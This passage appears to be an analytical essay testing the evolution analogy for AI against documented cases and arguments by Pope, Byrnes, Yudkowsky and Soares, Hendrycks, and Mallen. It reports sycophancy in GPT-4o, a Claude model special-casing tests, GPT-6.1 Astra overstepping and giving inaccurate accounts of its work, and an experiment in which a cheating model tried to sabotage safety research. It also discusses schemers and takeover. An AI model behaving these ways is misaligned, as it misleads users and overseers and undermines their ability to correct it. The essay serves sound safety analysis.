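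Mowshowitz's main objection is that the sudden jump in human progress is evidence for a sudden jump in AI. He argues that if human civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, people would now be less inclined to expect a sudden AI jump, so the jump that did happen should make them more inclined to expect one. He is right in principle, because a person's starting confidence has to equal the average of what it would become after each possible observation, weighted by how likely each one is. But the effect may be tiny. Suppose someone starts with 20 per cent confidence in a sudden AI jump and would drop to 2 per cent after seeing gradual human progress. If they had thought gradual progress very unlikely, seeing a jump instead would raise their confidence only slightly above 20 per cent.

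| How likely gradual human progress seemed beforehand | Confidence after seeing the sudden jump |
|---|---|
| 50% | 38% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 1% | 20.2% |

Pope's account implies that culture was almost certain to speed things up once it began. If so, the bottom row applies and human history hardly matters.

No jump in ability was measured in any of the documented regressions. The goblin case does support Pope's premise that AI already has something like culture, because GPT-5.5 picked up a fault, the use of creature words, from answers that an earlier model had written.

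### Are researchers the counterpart of evolution?

Steven Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) separates the usual analogy into three parts. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system about as broadly capable as a person.) First, an automatic outer process searches for an inner program. Second, the outer process does most of the design work. Third, the inner program is the finished intelligence and can work alone, just as a person can answer a hard question without needing several more generations of descendants.

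Byrnes expects AGI to have at most two of these features. He argues that automatic search is good at producing programs that are very complicated but need little compute to run, such as those that recognise trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms need a lot of compute to run but rest on fairly simple principles, so people design them and leave only a few settings to automatic search. He prefers a different comparison, shown here with a column added for GPT-4o.

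| In humans | In a program that plays Pac-Man | In GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The genome | The code for training and running it | The training recipe |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training | Gradient descent on examples and rewards |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained program | A finished model, such as HH |

Evolution doesn't appear in the table because the engineers who write the code take its place. Byrnes calls this "intelligent design, not evolution". He expects serious problems with the goals such systems develop under either analogy, and doesn't claim that design by engineers makes AI safer.

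GPT-4o best supports the claim that researchers' choices, not gradient steps, are the counterpart of evolution. Engineers reportedly kept training on user preferences because an earlier version had done well with users, so one version's success influenced how the next was trained. Llama 4 offers less support, because Meta tested many variants but nobody outside the company knows how the results affected later training. For the goblins and the code written to pass tests, the public evidence concerns gradient descent, which made those habits more common during training. Grok's faulty instructions and Claude's server bugs don't bear on the claim, because the weights stayed the same.

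Someone defending the claim could answer that it predicts gradient descent as the immediate cause. Byrnes compares training to an individual's learning, and a person's habits also come from learning that the genome makes possible. This is a good answer, but it means that finding out how a model learned a trait can't show whether researchers correspond to evolution.

A critic could also accept that researchers play evolution's role in the analogy but deny that much follows from it. Engineers add a reward term because they have a theory about it, because it is cheap, or because a rival uses it. Natural selection has no theories or budgets, so what it did to apes is a poor guide to what a product team will do.

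### Why a guilty reward term reveals little about selection

Tracing a trait to a reward term shows a developer how the model acquired the trait, but not why the term was in the training recipe. The team may have designed the term for a purpose, kept it because models trained with it did better than those trained without it, or left it in because nobody tested removing it. Only in the second case did researchers select the term by its results.

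Gradient descent treats the term the same way in all three histories, so an audit would be about equally likely to find the link in each. If the chance is 90 per cent in every case, an investigator who thought the three histories equally likely before the audit should still think so afterwards.

OpenAI designed the Nerdy reward behind the goblins for a purpose, and has published nothing to suggest that it kept the reward because models trained with it won a comparison. The evidence that researchers selected GPT-4o's user-preference signals is stronger, but it comes from what employees told reporters about why engineers kept them. The discovery that such signals can reward flattery is almost no evidence that researchers selected them.

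Finding that a reward term accounts for most of a trait weakens the explanation that the trait arose by chance in one candidate model and reached the public only because the company happened to pick that model.

### Does selecting on a proxy produce unwanted traits?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known argument from evolution to unintended goals in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* presents it as a warning against a natural assumption, that developers who keep selecting for friendly responses will end up with friendly AIs. Soares gave the argument in brief on the podcast Clearer Thinking:

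1. Our ancestors evolved a taste for sweet and fatty food, which led them to eat healthily in the surroundings they lived in.
2. Technology then changed the choices available, and people with the same taste invented fast food and Oreos.
3. A small difference between what a creature pursues and what its training favoured can therefore become a large one when circumstances change.
4. In the same way, the helpfulness of today's AIs probably won't carry over to the future.

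In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review of the book, Hanson (2025) paraphrases the general principle that even if you know natural selection or training produced a mind, you can infer little about what it will want outside the conditions that shaped it. One of his examples is sex with contraception.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution isn't a person and has no goals for humans to betray, but concedes that the argument can be restated without goals. Evolution then resembles a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, and the claim is that humans don't want to minimise it, so AIs won't want to minimise theirs. The restated argument depends on how similar evolution and AI training are, which Pope and Byrnes dispute.

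The best-supported claim in this dispute is the more modest one, that selecting on a proxy can produce unwanted traits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's special-casing is the clearest example, because passing the tests was a proxy for writing correct code. For GPT-4o, user approval was a proxy for good answers. The goblins came from a score for playfulness, and Chatbot Arena votes probably favoured the style of Meta's experimental Maverick. GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't bear on the claim yet, because OpenAI hasn't explained where the model's faults came from.

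But proxies don't always have this effect. In the best-of-N test by Sharma and colleagues, choosing answers by a reward model's score made some kinds of sycophancy less common.

Most of these cases also differ from the story about food. The taste for sugar served our ancestors well until their surroundings changed. GPT-4o's flattery probably earned reward from the beginning, so the fault was in the training signal and would have shown without any change of circumstances. OpenAI seems to have got what it trained for and then discovered that it didn't want it, which doesn't fit Soares's summary of his argument, "You don't get what you train for".

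The goblins are a little closer to the book's argument because they spread to conversations without the Nerdy prompt, where they earned no Nerdy reward. The experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues is closer still, because a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also tried to sabotage safety research. In both cases, training in one setting affected behaviour in another, but neither involved a system that gained new powers and then used them to pursue something its developers had not noticed.

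Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that today's models have few chances to do so. Their forecast is about much more capable systems that can create new options for themselves, as humans did with fast food. The documented cases can't refute that forecast, but they can't confirm it either, because the models flattered users and special-cased tests in situations much like those they had trained in.

### Can developers inspect a trait and reverse it?

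Selective breeding is an obvious reply to the argument about food, because breeders can check each generation, whereas nobody supervised human evolution to check that people still wanted what it favoured. Breeders who tested every generation for friendliness and kept only the friendly animals might preserve that trait while other abilities increased a great deal. Pope relies on a similar difference when he includes a lack of supervision among his conditions for repeating the human jump.

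Mowshowitz answers that reproduction does supervise human culture, but not well enough. For example, a religious movement whose members become monks and have no children limits its own growth. He thinks this check worked better when culture changed slowly, and that modern culture changes too fast for it. If he is right, whether we can supervise AI matters less than whether our supervision can keep up with it.

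| Case | When the developer knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery (HH) | Some staff had doubts before launch | Launched the model, then withdrew it within days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's special-casing | By launch | Released the model and reduced the habit in its successors |
| Goblins | After the launch of GPT-5.1 | Found the cause only after GPT-5.5 had begun training |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's overstepping | Before launch | Withheld the model |

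The warnings about GPT-4o show that inspecting a model isn't enough, because people still have to act on what they find, and OpenAI gave more weight to its A/B tests. But the rollback shows that developers can reverse a bad change in a way that natural selection can't. OpenAI had kept an earlier version and could return it to hundreds of millions of users at once, while natural selection has no stored copy of a species' ancestors to restore.

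That power was limited even in this case, because the restored model, GG, also flattered users. Users can also pressure a company to undo a repair, as they did after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. The goblin case shows that a developer may find a fault too late to keep it out of the next model. Grok's instructions and Claude's server bugs aren't evidence for or against this claim either, because they didn't change any trained trait.

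Someone on Pope's side could say that even the slowest of these repairs was instant by evolutionary standards, and that companies learn from their mistakes. For example, OpenAI ignored a vague warning in April 2025 but withheld a model with known faults 17 months later. This reply is strong for traits that people can see.

The argument that developers can correct unwanted traits is weaker for traits that are hard to notice. HH's flattery was so obvious that users were mocking it within a weekend. A subtler version might have pleased users, passed every test and produced no complaints. Mowshowitz raises a related doubt about Pope's hope of learning from experiments on current systems. He argues that to assume the lessons will still apply to far more capable systems is to assume the conclusion. The cases show that developers, unlike evolution, can notice and reverse a trait, but that they don't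 do so reliably.

### Will the market favour models that win approval?

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applied natural selection to competition among AI systems, arguing that competitive pressure would tend to favour selfish systems over ones that put human interests first. On this view, one developer's care may make little difference, because less careful rivals will gain ground.

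*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper on how far natural selection can explain advanced AI, uses alien life to illustrate the analogy with evolution. Natural selection is ruthlessly competitive, and altruism and cooperation evolve only under specific conditions, so aliens that evolved this way might share human vices such as selfishness and a hunger for power. Optimists about AI reply that the comparison fails here because people build AI systems and can leave those vices out.

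A more limited version of Hendrycks's argument predicts that approval-seeking models will do better in the market, whatever their developers intend. HH's success with test users and the outcry that brought GPT-4o back both fit this prediction. Chatbot Arena also gives companies a reason to release whichever variant voters like most.

Other events fit the analogy badly. Users also forced HH's withdrawal, which suggests that flattery can hurt a model in the market once it becomes obvious. By early 2026 hardly any users still chose GPT-4o. Meta released the weights of a version of Maverick that voters liked much less than the experimental one, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra despite its improvements on hard tasks. The goblins are barely relevant, since nothing suggests that they gained or lost OpenAI many customers.

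None of these cases tests the most important words in the prediction, "whatever their developers intend". OpenAI wanted people to like GPT-4o and used their approval both to train it and to choose it, so market pressure matched the company's intentions. A proper test would follow several companies over some years and see whether those that tried hard to avoid flattery lost customers or gave up trying. The public record of these cases contains no such comparison.

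A defender of the prediction would say that the market selects through companies' intentions. No company has to go bankrupt, because managers may copy a popular rival. OpenAI's attention to how often people returned to ChatGPT is consistent with this. But by the same reasoning, the market could favour frankness if customers who rely on a model for code or medical questions learn to value it. The prediction is plausible for casual conversation, where praise is pleasant and the effects of bad advice may take weeks to show, but much less plausible for work that customers can check.

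Even if the prediction is right, it does not establish Hendrycks's conclusion. A flattering model gives people what they like at the moment they ask, whereas a selfish system, in his sense, would gain at people's expense and resist their attempts to stop it. GPT-4o's popularity helped keep it in service for a while, but through its users' campaigning rather than any resistance by the model.

### The same behaviour with different motives

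"Approval-seeking" can mean that a model's behaviour tends to win approval, or that the model wants approval and acts to get it. The documented cases are evidence only of the first.

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioural selection model, which they proposed in 2025, helps to separate the two. It treats training as selection among "cognitive patterns", the things inside a model that drive its actions, and asks which patterns would lead to behaviour that keeps them in the model through to release. In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen describes three kinds that could all behave identically in training:

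- *Fitness-seekers* want reward, or continued influence, for its own sake.
- *Schemers* want influence because it will help them to reach some other long-term goal.
- *Kludges* are collections of narrower drives that happened to work in training. Mallen's examples include hard-coding test cases and saying sycophantic things.

The difference matters when circumstances change, for example if a flattering model discovered that raters had begun to reward criticism, or found a way to alter its own ratings.

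| What drives the flattery | If criticism began to earn reward | If it could alter its own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A desire for reward | It would switch to criticism | It would have a reason to do so |
| A long-term goal | It would switch if that helped to keep it in use | It would do so if that served the goal |
| A habit from training | It would keep flattering until retrained | It would have no particular reason to |

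This table simplifies, since a real model may mix all three, but it shows what kind of evidence is missing. OpenAI has published no such experiment on HH. HH's flattery, and even its apparent eagerness to prolong conversations, would look the same whether they came from a desire for approval or from a habit that ratings had strengthened.

The limited evidence favours habits over goals as the explanation for these traits. Mentions of goblins spread to situations where the Nerdy reward didn't apply, and a model skilfully pursuing reward would have had no reason to make them there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often noted its special cases in code comments, which would be odd if it were trying to deceive the programmer. GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate accounts of its own work are more worrying, but rewards for appearing to finish could produce them without any long-term aim. The attempted sabotage in the experiment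 by MacDiarmid and colleagues looks the most like the product of a goal, but the researchers had set up the training to teach cheating.

Mallen argues that a kludge is unlikely to pursue highly unprecedented strategies competently, whereas a capable reward-seeker might eventually manipulate people or try to take control. GPT-4o's flattery is therefore not evidence of an early form of the takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Few of these investigations looked for goals, so the lack of evidence for them is not evidence that models have none.

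Mallen acknowledges that the behavioural selection model has gaps of its own. It leaves out how reflection might change an AI's motives, and he thinks reflection could turn out to be their main cause. He also expects AI motives to keep changing after release if models gain better memory and communicate more with one another, much as culture has shaped what people want. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* starts instead from the idea that a chat model simulates a character it learned from text, which post-training then refines. It leaves open whether post-training also gives the model goals beyond the character's.
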